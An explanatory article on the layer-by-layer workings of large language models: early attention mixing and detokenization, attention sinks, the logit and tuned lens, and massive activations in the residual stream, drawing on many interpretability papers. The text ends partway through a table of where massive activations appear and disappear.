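# How large language models divide work across their layers: early mixing, middle compression and late refinement

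## How a decoder-only transformer processes text, and how its layers are measured

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Most of the major models share one design, the decoder-only transformer. Text enters at the bottom of a stack of layers, each layer adjusts the vectors that represent the text, and a prediction comes out at the top. The stack has 12 to 96 or more layers, according to the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025). All the layers contain the same parts, but their learned weights differ, and layers near the bottom, in the middle and near the top do measurably different things. Researchers disagree about where the divisions fall and what causes them.

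### One short sentence through the model

Jurafsky and Martin use the unfinished sentence "Thanks for all the" as an example. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each one with its number in a fixed vocabulary, here 5, 4000, 10532 and 2224. Each number identifies one row of a large table, the embedding matrix. That row, a vector of d numbers, is the token's starting point. In the original 2017 transformer, d was 512. Many models also place a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, which doesn't represent a word, before the text, but this example omits it.

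Every layer has two sublayers, attention and then a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP). The attention sublayer consists of several heads that work in parallel, eight of them in the original design. Inside a head, three learned matrices turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. To update the vector for "the", the head takes the dot product of its query with the key of every token up to and including "the" itself, and divides by the square root of the key's length dₖ to keep the numbers moderate. The softmax function then exponentiates these scores and divides each by their total, which leaves positive weights that add up to one. The head multiplies the values by these weights and sums them:

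αᵢⱼ = softmax over j ≤ i of (qᵢ · kⱼ / √dₖ)

outputᵢ = Σ αᵢⱼ vⱼ, summed over j ≤ i

Another matrix maps the result back to d numbers. The restriction j ≤ i is the causal mask. In practice, the model adds −∞ to the score of every later token, and softmax turns that into a weight of zero. Without the mask, a model in training could copy the token it has to predict.

The weights αᵢⱼ form a square table, the attention matrix, with one row per token. The row for "Thanks" has one non-zero weight, on "Thanks" itself, and the row for "the" has four. The first token can attend only to itself, so its vector at every layer depends only on its own embedding, as Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) point out in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*. A BOS token in first place therefore has the same vectors whatever text follows it.

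Dot products between queries and keys do not reflect word order unless the model adds position information. The Llama models and many others use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. The score between two tokens then depends on both their content and the distance between them.

The MLP processes each token's vector separately, using the same weights at every position. It widens the vector, typically to three or four times d in current models, applies a nonlinear function and projects the result back to d numbers.

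After the last layer, the model normalises the vector for "the" and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix to get a score (a logit) for each item in the vocabulary. Another softmax turns the scores into probabilities, including the probability that the next word is "fish". To generate text, the model picks a token from this distribution, appends it and runs again. The vector for "the" therefore enters the first layer representing that word and usually leaves the last layer representing the next one, a change that a theory of depth has to explain.

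### Why the contributions add up

Two lines describe a whole layer:

h' = h + Attention(Norm(h))

h'' = h' + MLP(Norm(h'))

Here h is a token's vector on entering the layer and h'' the vector on leaving it. Norm rescales the vector to a standard length. In the common version, RMSNorm, it computes √d · h / ‖h‖, apart from a learned scale for each coordinate. The important detail is that only a copy of h goes through Norm and into the sublayer. The vector h itself carries on unchanged, and the model adds the sublayer's output to it. Applying the two lines again and again gives

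final vector = embedding + all attention outputs + all MLP outputs.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. Whatever a sublayer adds to the stream stays there unless a later sublayer adds its negative. The running sum also makes a layer's contribution easy to isolate. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) defines it as h'' − h, the stream leaving the layer minus the stream entering it.

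Later terms in the sum depend on earlier ones because each sublayer computes its output from the stream at that point. Removing an early term therefore usually changes the later ones.

This arrangement is called pre-norm. The 2017 transformer was post-norm. It normalised the stream itself after each addition, which rescaled everything earlier sublayers had contributed, so the plain sum above does not hold for it. Most major models now use pre-norm, as *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) describes. That paper counts each sublayer as a "block", so Llama 3 8B has 64 blocks, but it has 32 layers if attention and MLP are counted together as one layer. Giving depth as a percentage of the total avoids this confusion and allows comparison between models of different sizes.

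### Mixing, and the account under test

Attention is the only operation in the transformer that moves information from one token to another. The embedding table, the normalisation, the MLP and the unembedding matrix each handle one position at a time. Elhage and colleagues separate an attention head's work into two parts. The attention weights determine which tokens the information comes from, and the value and output matrices determine what information moves. Researchers who study how much a layer "mixes" tokens therefore look at its attention patterns. However, a large weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero moves almost no information, and a layer that does little mixing still works on vectors that earlier layers have already mixed.

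*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) proposes an account called Mix-Compress-Refine. According to this account, attention is diffuse in the first 20% of depth, and each token gathers information broadly from the text before it. Then a massive activation, an extremely large value in a few coordinates, appears on one token, usually BOS. From 20% to 85% of depth, the token vectors as a group compress into a few dominant directions, and many heads direct most of their attention to that one token (an attention sink), which largely halts mixing. From 85% to 100%, the token vectors become more similar in length, heads switch to sharp patterns such as attending to the token itself or the one before, and the model refines its prediction of the next token. In a 32-layer model, the boundaries would fall after roughly the sixth and twenty-seventh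 layers, but they vary, and in some models the mixing phase lasts for only the first layer. The paper also argues that the massive activation causes both the compression and the sinks.

The idea of ordered stages predates these models. In 2019 Tenney and colleagues described BERT, a transformer that takes in text from both directions, as having grammatical information in its lower layers and information about meaning in its higher ones.

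### Measuring attention: mixing score and sink rate

The mixing score is the average entropy of the rows of an attention matrix. For a text of T tokens,

mixing score = (1/T) Σᵢ H(row i), where H(row i) = −Σⱼ αᵢⱼ log αᵢⱼ.

Suppose the token "the" spreads its attention evenly over the four tokens, with a weight of ¼ on each. The entropy of that row is log 4, or about 1.39 with natural logarithms. If all the weight falls on one token, the entropy is 0. A row with weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 has an entropy of about 0.94. A head scores zero whether it always attends to BOS, the current token or the previous token, so a low mixing score shows that attention is narrow but not which tokens receive it.

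Entropy also depends on text length. An even row over 1,000 tokens has an entropy of 6.9, five times that of an even row over four. Dividing each row's entropy by its maximum would put long and short rows on the same scale from 0 to 1. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues' printed formula does not include this division, and they do not state the scale of their reported values, which run from about 0.3 to 0.75. The absolute values are therefore hard to interpret, but comparisons between layers of one model on the same texts are still informative.

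The sink rate separates out the heads that attend to the first token. Gu and colleagues average the first column of each head's attention matrix, which gives the mean attention that the first token receives, and then count the heads whose average exceeds a threshold:

sink score of a head = (1/T) Σᵢ αᵢ₁

sink rate = share of heads with a sink score above 0.3

Gu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose the threshold. They settled on 0.3 because it is fairly strict and less sensitive to text length than higher values, and they advise holding the length fixed, for instance at 64 tokens. Length matters because even a head that spreads its attention evenly can exceed the threshold on a short text. On four tokens, its first-column weights are 1, ½, ⅓ and ¼, which average 0.52, so it would count as a sink. On 64 tokens, the same head averages about 0.07, well below the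 threshold. Gu and colleagues computed one rate for a whole model, while Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues compute one for each layer, which shows how the rate changes with depth.

### Measuring vectors: token norm and matrix-based entropy

The token norm is the length of a token's vector in the residual stream at a given layer, ‖h‖ = √(h₁² + h₂² + … + h_d²). Studies usually track it separately for the BOS token and for the other tokens. Norm removes differences in length before each sublayer, but the sublayer's output is added to the unnormalised stream, and the longer the stream vector is, the less a given output can change its direction. Adding a vector of length 10 at right angles turns a stream vector of length 10 by 45 degrees, but turns one of length 1,000 by only about half a degree. Csordás and colleagues therefore report each layer's contribution relative to the stream it is added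 to, ‖h'' − h‖ / ‖h‖.

Matrix-based entropy describes all the token vectors of a text together. Stack them as the rows of a matrix X and compute its singular values σⱼ, which measure how far the rows extend along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Then

pⱼ = σⱼ² / Σₖ σₖ², and H(X) = −Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ.

If four token vectors have equal lengths and point in four perpendicular directions, each pⱼ is ¼ and the entropy is log 4 again. If all four point the same way, the entropy is 0. The quantity e^H is a rough count of the directions in use, which is 4 in the first case and 1 in the second. Because the calculation squares each vector's length, a single very long vector can lower the entropy almost by itself.

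*Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) defines the measure through the eigenvalues of XXᵀ, which are the squared singular values of X, so the result is the same. The paper applies it in two ways. Prompt entropy uses the token vectors within one text. Dataset entropy first averages the token vectors of each text and then compares the averages across many texts, so it measures how widely the model spreads out different inputs. The compression that Mix-Compress-Refine describes is a fall in prompt entropy.

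### Reading a layer, and removing one

The logit lens shows what the model would predict if it stopped early. It takes the vector h from an intermediate layer and applies the model's own final normalisation and unembedding matrix W:

logit lens(h) = Norm(h) · W

This amounts to assuming that the remaining layers add nothing. The method worked reasonably well on GPT-2, but Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found it unreliable on some other models. On BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top prediction in more than half the layers was often the input token. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, it systematically favoured some vocabulary items until the very end of the network. These failures arise partly because different layers can represent the same feature in different ways, while the unembedding matrix fits only the final layer's representation.

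Their remedy, the tuned lens, adds a learned correction for each layer:

tuned lens(h) = logit lens(A·h + b)

Each layer has its own matrix A and vector b. Training keeps the model fixed and adjusts A and b to minimize the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the lens's distribution and the model's final distribution. Because the lens is trained to match the model's output rather than to predict the correct next word, training doesn't reward it for learning facts about language that the model lacks.

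A linear probe tests whether a layer's vectors contain information about a property other than the next token, such as whether a sentence is positive or negative. Researchers run labelled texts through the frozen model, save the vectors at one layer, train a linear classifier on them and test it on new texts, then repeat this for every layer. High accuracy shows that a linear function can recover the property from that layer, but not that the model uses the property. Belrose and colleagues warn that probes can rely on features that have nothing to do with the model's performance.

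Skipping a layer is an intervention, so it gives more direct evidence about what the layer is for. The experimenter sets the layer's output equal to its input, h'' = h, and runs the rest of the model. This works because the stream is additive, so the next layer still receives a vector of the right size, with only the skipped layer's contribution missing. Csordás and colleagues compare the final probabilities with and without the skip, and also measure the effect on each later layer. If c is a later layer's contribution in the normal run and c* is its contribution after the skip, the effect is ‖c − c*‖ / ‖c‖. They report the maximum over tokens and prompts instead of the average because some late layers may matter only for the rare text that requires deep computation.

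## Early layers: combining information from several tokens

The embedding matrix gives a token the same starting vector wherever it appears. If "poor" is split into "po" and "or", and "error" into "err" and "or", the first layer receives the same vector for "or" in both words. Only attention can then distinguish the two, by bringing in information from the preceding token. Mix-Compress-Refine places most of this mixing in the first 20% of the model's depth.

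### How much the early layers mix

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measure mixing scores of about 0.7 to 0.75 in the earliest layers. The scores then fall abruptly to between 0.3 and 0.4, in some models right after the first layer. Early heads also tend to put little weight on the BOS token or the current token, so most of their attention must go to other tokens. Gemma 7B is a partial exception, since some of its early heads attend mainly to the current token. *Attention Projection Mixing with Exogenous Anchors* (2026) reports the same high-entropy start in its baseline, an ordinary transformer.

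A score of 0.7 could mean narrow or broad attention, depending on the scale, which the paper doesn't state. If 0.7 is a raw entropy in natural logarithms, it corresponds to attention spread evenly over e^0.7, or about two tokens. If it is a fraction of the maximum entropy for a 1,000-token text, the entropy is 4.8, which corresponds to an even spread over about 125 tokens. The second reading fits the paper's description of early attention as diffuse much better.

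Even then, the score understates mixing. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, point out that the causal mask lets row i spread over only i tokens, so its entropy can't exceed log i. On a four-token text, a head that spreads its attention as evenly as the mask allows has row entropies of 0, 0.69, 1.10 and 1.39. Their average, divided by log 4, is 0.57 instead of 1. On 1,000 tokens the same head would score 0.86. The corrected version leaves out the first row and divides every other row by its own maximum:

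mixing score = (1/(T − 1)) Σ H(row i) / log i, summed over i from 2 to T

A head that spreads its attention evenly now scores 1 at any sequence length. Blayney and colleagues add that mixing often peaks in the early layers, but Llama models can also mix heavily in the middle layers.

The amount of early mixing hardly depends on the text. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues ran 20,000 prompts from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and compared those that produced the strongest attention to the BOS token with those that produced the weakest. In Pythia 410M, the two groups differed in the middle and late layers, but their early mixing scores were almost the same. Bloom 1.7B and Qwen2 7B showed the same pattern. The scores measure only how widely attention spreads. A head can distribute its weights the same way over two texts and still move different information, because the content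 comes from the value vectors.

### Joining the pieces of a word

The best-understood function of early attention is detokenization, which combines word pieces into a representation of the whole word or name. Tokenizers split text based on statistics, so the pieces often mean little by themselves. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) studied detokenization using words that a model's tokenizer stores as one token. They fed in each word whole, then split it artificially and fed in the pieces, so that they could compare the representation built from the pieces with that of the whole word.

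The measure of success is the cosine similarity, in the second-to-last layer, between the vector at the last piece of the split word and the vector for the whole word. It is 0.91 for "po" + "or" but only 0.48 for "err" + "or". The measure tracks the model's predictions reasonably well. Among the fifth of splits with the highest similarity, the model's top next-token prediction was the same for the split word and the whole word 78% of the time, compared with 24% in the lowest fifth. When Llama 2 7B received "advanced" as "advance" + "d", it predicted continuations such as "raft" and "iet", apparently treating the "d" as the start of "draft" or "diet".

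Busigin and Pinter used activation patching to find where the joining happens. They copied the output of one component from one run into another, let the second run continue, and checked how the result changed. Suppose the model is processing "err" + "or", but the second layer's attention output at "or" is replaced with the one from a "po" + "or" run. If the late vector then moves towards "poor", that attention output must have carried information about "po".

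Across 6,409 such pairs in Llama 2 7B, patching the second layer's attention closed 53% of the gap between the failed and successful runs, more than any other single component. (Busigin and Pinter call this Layer 1 because they count from zero.) Patching anything earlier had no effect. On a measure suited to both split words and ordinary two-word sequences, such as "the cat" and "a cat", the same patch closed 50.8% of the gap for split words and 6.2% for the two-word sequences. Early attention therefore carries information between ordinary words too, but it has about eight times as much effect when the pieces form one word.

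Attention only delivers the ingredients. Busigin and Pinter also paired words with the same first piece, such as "folder" and "food", both of which begin with "fo". Here, attention brings nearly the same information to the last piece in both runs, and patching its output closed just 1% of the gap. Patching the output of the second layer's MLP closed 53%. For "po" + "or", then, the steps are as follows:

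1. The token "or" enters the second layer with a vector that contains almost nothing about "po".
2. A few attention heads read the value vector at "po" and add a small signal to the vector at "or".
3. The MLP combines this signal with what is already at "or" and pushes the result towards "poor".
4. The next few layers complete the word.

Three heads account for most of the attention effect, and patching their outputs together closed 39% of the gap. The effect came almost entirely from the value vectors. Patching the attention patterns made almost no difference, which fits the finding that the spread of early attention stays constant while its content changes. The signal is weak, as these heads' output has an average cosine similarity of only 0.053 with the embedding of the whole word. When Busigin and Pinter raised the MLP's output from zero to its normal strength, similarity to the whole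 word climbed smoothly from 0.78 to 0.95, without the jump expected from a lookup that either finds the word or fails.

### Longer words and other models

Words split into more than two pieces need more layers to combine, because some of the information travels in stages. In a five-piece word, the middle pieces pick up information about the first piece and pass it along. Each does this over two or three layers, starting about one layer after the piece before it. When Busigin and Pinter corrupted all the middle positions at once, similarity at the last piece fell by as much as 21%, compared with 9% in three-piece words, which have only one middle piece. The number of layers needed still grows slowly as words are split into more pieces. In Llama 2 7B, counting layers from zero, two-piece words reach 80% of the successful result by layer 2 and six-piece words by layer 6, about a fifth of the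 way through the model.

The same two-stage process appeared in all twelve models that Busigin and Pinter tested, but its depth varied with the way the model represents position. They give a range of 1 to 5 layers for models with RoPE and 5 to 10 for models with learned absolute positions, which add a trained vector for each position to the token embedding. BLOOM-7B1 uses a third scheme, ALiBi, which lowers attention scores in proportion to distance. The results by word length show how far the schemes separate:

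| Position scheme | Models | Two pieces | Three pieces | Four pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 6 | 1–3 | 2–5 | 5–6 |
| ALiBi | 1 | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| Learned absolute | 5 | 5–10 | 8–14 | 11–17 |

Each entry is the first layer, counting from zero, at which patching the residual stream at the last piece closes at least 80% of the gap.

Busigin and Pinter suggest that a RoPE head can pick out the previous token directly, while a model with absolute positions must first determine which token is adjacent. They haven't tested this explanation, and their sample of twelve existing models is small, with many features varying together. Comparing GPT-J 6B with GPT-Neo 1.3B removes two of those differences, because both use the same tokenizer and training corpus. GPT-J, which uses RoPE, reaches the 80% mark at layer 1, while GPT-Neo, which uses learned positions, reaches it at layer 5. The two models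 also differ in size, but size alone doesn't explain the overall split, since the RoPE group includes models with only 410 million and one billion parameters.

These depths don't all fall within the mixing phase. BLOOM-7B1 has 30 layers, so it is still combining the tokens of a four-token word past the halfway point, well beyond the 20% boundary. Mixing may slow in the middle layers, but it can't stop there altogether.

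A simple probe can detect early on whether the joining will work. Busigin and Pinter averaged the early-layer vectors of successful splits and of failed ones, then scored new words by how far their vectors point along the difference between the two averages. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing would give 0.5. In Llama 2 7B, the AUROC was 0.94 for words in isolation and 0.97 for words within Wikipedia sentences. Across the twelve models, it ranged from 0.76 to 0.94 for isolated words and from 0.86 to 0.99 for words in sentences. These figures are somewhat inflated because the test used only the top and bottom fifths of the splits and left out the ambiguous 60% between them.

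All this evidence concerns common English words that the tokenizer would normally leave whole. The method can't cover rare terms and names that have no single token, which are the words for which detokenization matters most. To study such words, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2025) took the internal vector at the last piece of an out-of-vocabulary word and fed it back to the model as an input embedding. In *From Tokens to Words*, they report that the model could treat this vector as the complete word, although it had never received such a vector in training. They place detokenization in the early and middle layers, and found that it also works on words with typos.

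In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) looked for heads that do this on words that the tokenizer actually splits. They compared 16-token inputs that end in a four-token word, such as "shenanigans", with inputs that don't. In an early layer of Pythia 2.8B, they found a head in which the word's last token attended most strongly to its first token. This pattern was absent in the comparison inputs. Such heads are called subjoiner heads. The patching results make it more plausible that the head combines the word's tokens, which attention weights alone don't establish.

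### What the weights show without running the model

Part of the mechanism is visible in the trained weights. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, examined the first attention layer of the smallest GPT-2. This model adds a learned position vector p to each token embedding e, so the score that token i gives token j, before softmax and apart from the usual scaling, is

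score(i, j) = (eᵢ + pᵢ) W (eⱼ + pⱼ)ᵀ / (σᵢσⱼ) + b (eⱼ + pⱼ)ᵀ / σⱼ

Here W combines the head's query and key matrices, b comes from a bias in the query, and σ is the factor by which normalisation divides each vector. Multiplying out the brackets gives six terms. One, eᵢWeⱼᵀ / (σᵢσⱼ), measures the affinity between two tokens. Two others contain position vectors in place of token embeddings.

The affinity term pairs up pieces of words. For head 7, Kamoda and colleagues fixed the current token as "iens" and scored all 50,257 vocabulary items as possible earlier tokens. The top two were "sap" and "Al", which complete "sapiens" and "Aliens". For "Jackson", the top tokens included "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael". Averaged over current tokens, the term separated frequent token pairs from rare ones with an AUROC of 0.88. Head 1 favours earlier copies of the same token, so it contributes little to joining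 different pieces and scored only 0.40.

The position terms favour nearby tokens. One term rises steadily towards the current position and another oscillates, but softmax nearly removes the oscillation and leaves the preference for nearby tokens. On real text, head 7 followed the predicted pattern, but head 1 did not because its token affinities are strong enough to override position.

A head that attends to a likely partner nearby can begin joining tokens but not finish. Busigin and Pinter's patching closed only 2.3% of the gap after the second layer of GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 XL, so nearly all the joining in those larger models happens later. Kamoda and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't explain how the model avoids merging neighbouring words that are already complete. The decomposition also relies on learned position embeddings and bias terms, which most newer models lack.

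### Are early layers broad or local?

Detokenization mostly requires attention to the last few tokens, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that early layers gather information broadly. Lad and colleagues measured how much attention each token gives to the previous 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 tokens, and they report the total for the previous five in a summary across model families. Early layers had a strong bias towards nearby tokens, and attention became less local with depth. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues, however, describe the same part of the network as diffuse.

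Both can be right, because the two measures capture different things. Entropy doesn't measure distance, since shuffling the attention weights among the visible tokens leaves it unchanged. The share of attention on the previous five tokens does reflect distance, but it doesn't show how the remaining attention is distributed.

An attention head can have high entropy and still strongly favour nearby tokens. At the 1,000th token in a text, for example, a head might give half its attention to the previous five tokens, in equal parts, and spread the other half evenly over the remaining 995. The entropy of its attention would be 4.95, or 0.72 of the maximum, which is about what Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues report for early layers if their scores are fractions of the maximum. Yet the five nearest tokens would receive a hundred times the 0.5% that an even spread would give them. Both papers also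 average over heads, so a layer could reach the same averages with a few heads that focus on neighbours and many that spread widely.

Lad and colleagues find that attention becomes less local with depth. This doesn't necessarily mean that deeper layers use information from more of the text, and the fall in mixing scores suggests that they often don't. For example, a middle-layer head that sends nearly all its weight to the BOS token scores low on both locality and mixing.

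If the scores are normalised, it is therefore fair to call early attention "broad", but the interventions have only shown it joining adjacent tokens. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also say the early layers capture global context, but their evidence for this consists of attention patterns and entropy scores. They did not test what the widely spread part of the attention contributes.

### Why mixing might have to be brief

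Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues believe the mixing phase is short because too much averaging would make the token vectors alike, though they don't test this directly. The reasoning is that an attention head outputs weighted averages, and averages of overlapping sets of vectors lie closer together than the vectors themselves.

If a layer replaces each token's vector with an even average of the vectors that token can attend to, the vectors become more alike. With two tokens, the first can attend only to itself, so its vector x₁ stays the same. The second token's vector, x₂, becomes (x₁ + x₂)/2, which halves the difference between them. After ten such layers, about a thousandth of the difference is left. With more tokens, every vector also drifts towards the first, and the matrix of token vectors approaches rank one, where all its rows point in a single direction. This process is called rank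 collapse. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues cite a 2021 proof by Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas that repeated self-attention causes it in simplified settings without residual connections.

Residual connections change the arithmetic because a real layer adds the average to the existing vector. The first token becomes 2x₁ and the second becomes 1.5x₂ + 0.5x₁. The difference between them grows by half while the first vector doubles, so the difference relative to the first vector shrinks by a quarter per layer. About 6% of the original relative difference remains after ten layers, or 63% if each layer adds only a tenth of the average. Real layers can also push tokens apart, because the value and output matrices can reverse the sign of what attention adds, and the MLP transforms each token's vector nonlinearly.

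The rescaling in normalisation doesn't change a vector's direction, so it can't by itself separate two tokens that already point the same way. In a pre-norm model, though, it can weaken the averaging in later layers, because a layer's output changes the direction of a residual-stream vector less when that vector is longer. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also cite a 2024 analysis by Wu and colleagues, which found that normalisation can prevent the loss of rank. A trained model may therefore have to counter a tendency to collapse, possibly with attention sinks, but the proof doesn't show that a standard transformer would collapse if its mixing phase lasted longer.

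Looped models, which pass the text through the same layers several times, give some evidence that early mixing doesn't strictly have to be brief. Blayney and colleagues found that most of them repeat a cycle of high and low mixing on every pass. Ouro 1.4B loops its whole stack, including the early layers, and its mixing profile within each loop resembled that of an ordinary Llama model moderately well (a correlation of 0.47 averaged over four loops). Blayney and colleagues argue that such models develop the usual stages even though further loops improve their performance, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the stages exist to limit the harm done by depth. However, Ouro gets worse when it runs for more loops than it had in training. Huginn-0125, whose mixing profile doesn't resemble the ordinary one (a correlation of −0.24), holds steady or improves under the same test. But Huginn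 also feeds the original input back in on every loop, which would restore some of the differences between tokens that averaging removes.

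## How token norms change with depth

In the Mix-Compress-Refine account, the mixing phase ends when one token's vector becomes extremely long. In Llama 2 7B, this happens within a single layer. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024), which named the phenomenon, tracked the three largest values in the residual stream across 100 texts. These values appear in the second of the model's 32 layers, stay almost constant until the thirtieth and then shrink. In the 13B version, they appear in the fourth layer.

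A few large coordinates can largely determine a vector's norm. If a vector has 4,096 coordinates, each of size 1, its norm is 64. Raising one coordinate to 2,000 increases the norm to about 2,001. By the 2024 paper's rule of thumb, a value is massive if its size exceeds 100 and is at least 1,000 times the median size in its layer.

### Why the values last, and what removes them

Sun and colleagues describe three stages. One or two early sublayers write huge values into a few coordinates of the first token. The sublayers that follow add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller to those coordinates, so the huge values stay in the running sum. Near the end, one or more sublayers write values about as large as the early ones but with the opposite sign. If an early sublayer adds 2,000 to a coordinate and the middle layers add another 30 in total, a late contribution of −2,010 leaves 20.

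If this account is right, massive activations should not last in a network without residual connections, where layers don't add to a running sum. In *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) removed these connections and found that massive activations still emerged in early layers but mostly did not carry through the network.

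In the layers where the huge values persist, the token that carries them has almost the same normalised vector whatever the input. Normalisation shrinks its ordinary coordinates almost to nothing and leaves the few huge ones in nearly fixed proportions. In *Massive Spikes in LLMs are Bias Vectors*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that this token's normalised coordinates in Llama 2 7B had a variance of about 0.0001 across inputs, compared with about 1 for content tokens. They replaced the token's vector with a precomputed average without harming the model's performance.

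However, the model's accuracy depends on the constant. When Fahradyan and colleagues set the six largest activations in Pythia 160M to zero, accuracy fell from 41.2% to 21.1%. Zeroing six random activations left it at 40.6%. They argue that massive activations make a network more robust by pushing its internal vectors away from the thresholds at which its units switch on or off, so that small changes to the input have less effect. In a small GPT trained on Shakespeare, zeroing the four largest activations cut the share of predictions that survived an adversarial change to the input from 59% to 2%. But it also cut ordinary accuracy from 63% to 26%, so the result may reflect general damage rather than a specific loss of robustness.

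### How an MLP produces such large values

Most current models use a type of MLP called SwiGLU:

MLP(x) = W_down · (SiLU(W_gate · x) ⊙ (W_up · x))

Here x is the token's normalised vector and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^−z) is close to z when z is large and positive, and close to zero when z is large and negative. Each hidden unit therefore multiplies two measurements of the same input. If both measure the same direction, and the input's component in that direction is large and positive, doubling the component roughly quadruples the product.

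Sun and colleagues found that a few output coordinates of the early MLP in Llama 2 7B behave almost exactly like this. For such a coordinate k,

outputₖ ≈ λₖ (s · x)² = λₖ · d · cos²θ

where s is a fixed direction of length 1, λₖ is an unusually large gain and θ is the angle between s and x. The factor d appears because normalisation gives x a length of √d. With d = 4,096, a token that points exactly along s produces an output of 4,096λₖ, while a token in a random direction produces about λₖ on average. The affected coordinates share nearly the same s, so they all become huge together and in fixed ratios. Gains this large occur only in the sublayers that create or cancel massive activations.

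The derivation assumes that SiLU leaves its input almost unchanged. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, checked this in six models and found it approximately true in only one. They instead trace the effect to one coordinate of the MLP's input, which is coordinate 894 in Llama 3.2 1B. In one random five-token text, this coordinate was 8.8 for the first token and between −0.8 and 1.0 for the others. The first token's other coordinates were all below 2 in absolute value. The MLP turned the 8.8 into outputs of around 400.

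To test whether the coordinate was the cause, Mao and colleagues fed the MLP random vectors and moved the largest value into a chosen position. The output contained massive activations when the value went into coordinate 894, but not when it went into coordinate 0 or 1742. In their analysis, as the coordinate's value v increases, SiLU shuts off some hidden units and passes the rest almost unchanged, so the output approaches v² times a fixed vector. In both accounts, then, the MLP squares the input's component along one direction, which Mao and colleagues find is close to a single coordinate.

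Very large activations also appear without SwiGLU. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with different MLPs and recorded the largest activation in each. It was 3,818 with SwiGLU and 3,369 with an older two-layer design that uses the GELU function. It was 688 with a single linear layer and 637 with extra attention in place of the MLPs. In these last two models, the values built up gradually over several layers. The nonlinear MLP explains why the jump is so abrupt and large, but training produces outlying values even without it.

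### Why the first token?

Because the first token attends only to itself, its attention output is its normalised vector multiplied by a matrix that combines the value and output matrices of all the heads. This matrix is the same for every text, so training can shape it to turn first tokens towards the direction s, and later tokens cannot affect the result.

Sun and colleagues tested this by placing each vocabulary item in the first position. Depending on the model, between 98.4% and 99.9% of items developed massive activations there. Most of the rest were rare characters from scripts with little training data, whose embeddings had hardly moved from their initial values. Items rarely developed massive activations at later positions.

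A fixed matrix alone doesn't explain how more than 100,000 different embeddings end up pointing in a similar direction, but they don't have to match s closely. Because of the square and the high gain, a token with a cosine of only 0.3 to s gets an output about 370 times that of a random direction. Sun and colleagues found that these tokens' vectors differed from one another before the decisive MLP and became nearly identical after it.

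Full stops and line breaks sometimes develop massive activations even when they appear later in a text. Their embeddings align with the learned scales in RMSNorm, so their vectors are unusually long after normalisation. Many early heads then attend from the token to itself, which isolates it much as the causal mask isolates the first token.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues treat it as significant that massive activations emerge at the same layer whatever the text. The causal mask guarantees this in a model with a BOS token, so a real test needs a model without one. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3 4B, which has no BOS token, on maths problems, logic questions and passages to continue, ranging from about 10 to over 1,000 tokens. Massive activations always emerged at the same layer.

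### One layer or several?

Shi and colleagues (ICML 2026) attribute massive activations to a single "Massive Emergence Layer", which is layer 7 in Qwen3 4B. At this layer, the first token's largest coordinates are the ones where RMSNorm's learned scales are largest. Its normalised vector is therefore much longer than those of the other tokens, and the MLP amplifies it further. This fits the finding that one large input coordinate triggers the MLP.

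Their own ablations complicate the claim that one layer is responsible for massive activations. Removing the RMSNorm before that layer's MLP made the massive activation much smaller but did not eliminate it. When they removed the MLP itself, massive activations still appeared in the middle layers, although these faded with depth, so other parts of the network must also be able to produce large values.

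Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed the MLP's contribution to the BOS token alone, in different numbers of layers depending on the model. In Llama 3 8B, removing it in the first layer kept the BOS norm to at most twice that of the other tokens, when it is normally at least a hundred times larger. They ablated two layers in Qwen2 7B and four in Pythia 410M because both models build up the massive activation in stages. Shi and colleagues, by contrast, place the jump in Llama 3.1 8B at layer 6. Both results could hold if the first layer starts a process that a later layer amplifies, but neither paper tested this, and they studied different versions of Llama.

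### Where the values appear and disappear

Sun and colleagues list the sublayers that create and cancel the massive activations. Dividing each sublayer's number by the total gives its relative depth:

| Model | Layers | Values appear | Values disappear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 6% | 97% |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 10% | 98–99% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 14–18% | 96–98% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48 | 10% | 94–99% |
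| Qwen3 8B | 36 | 19% | 97–100% |
| Qwen3 14B | 40 | 18% | 99% |

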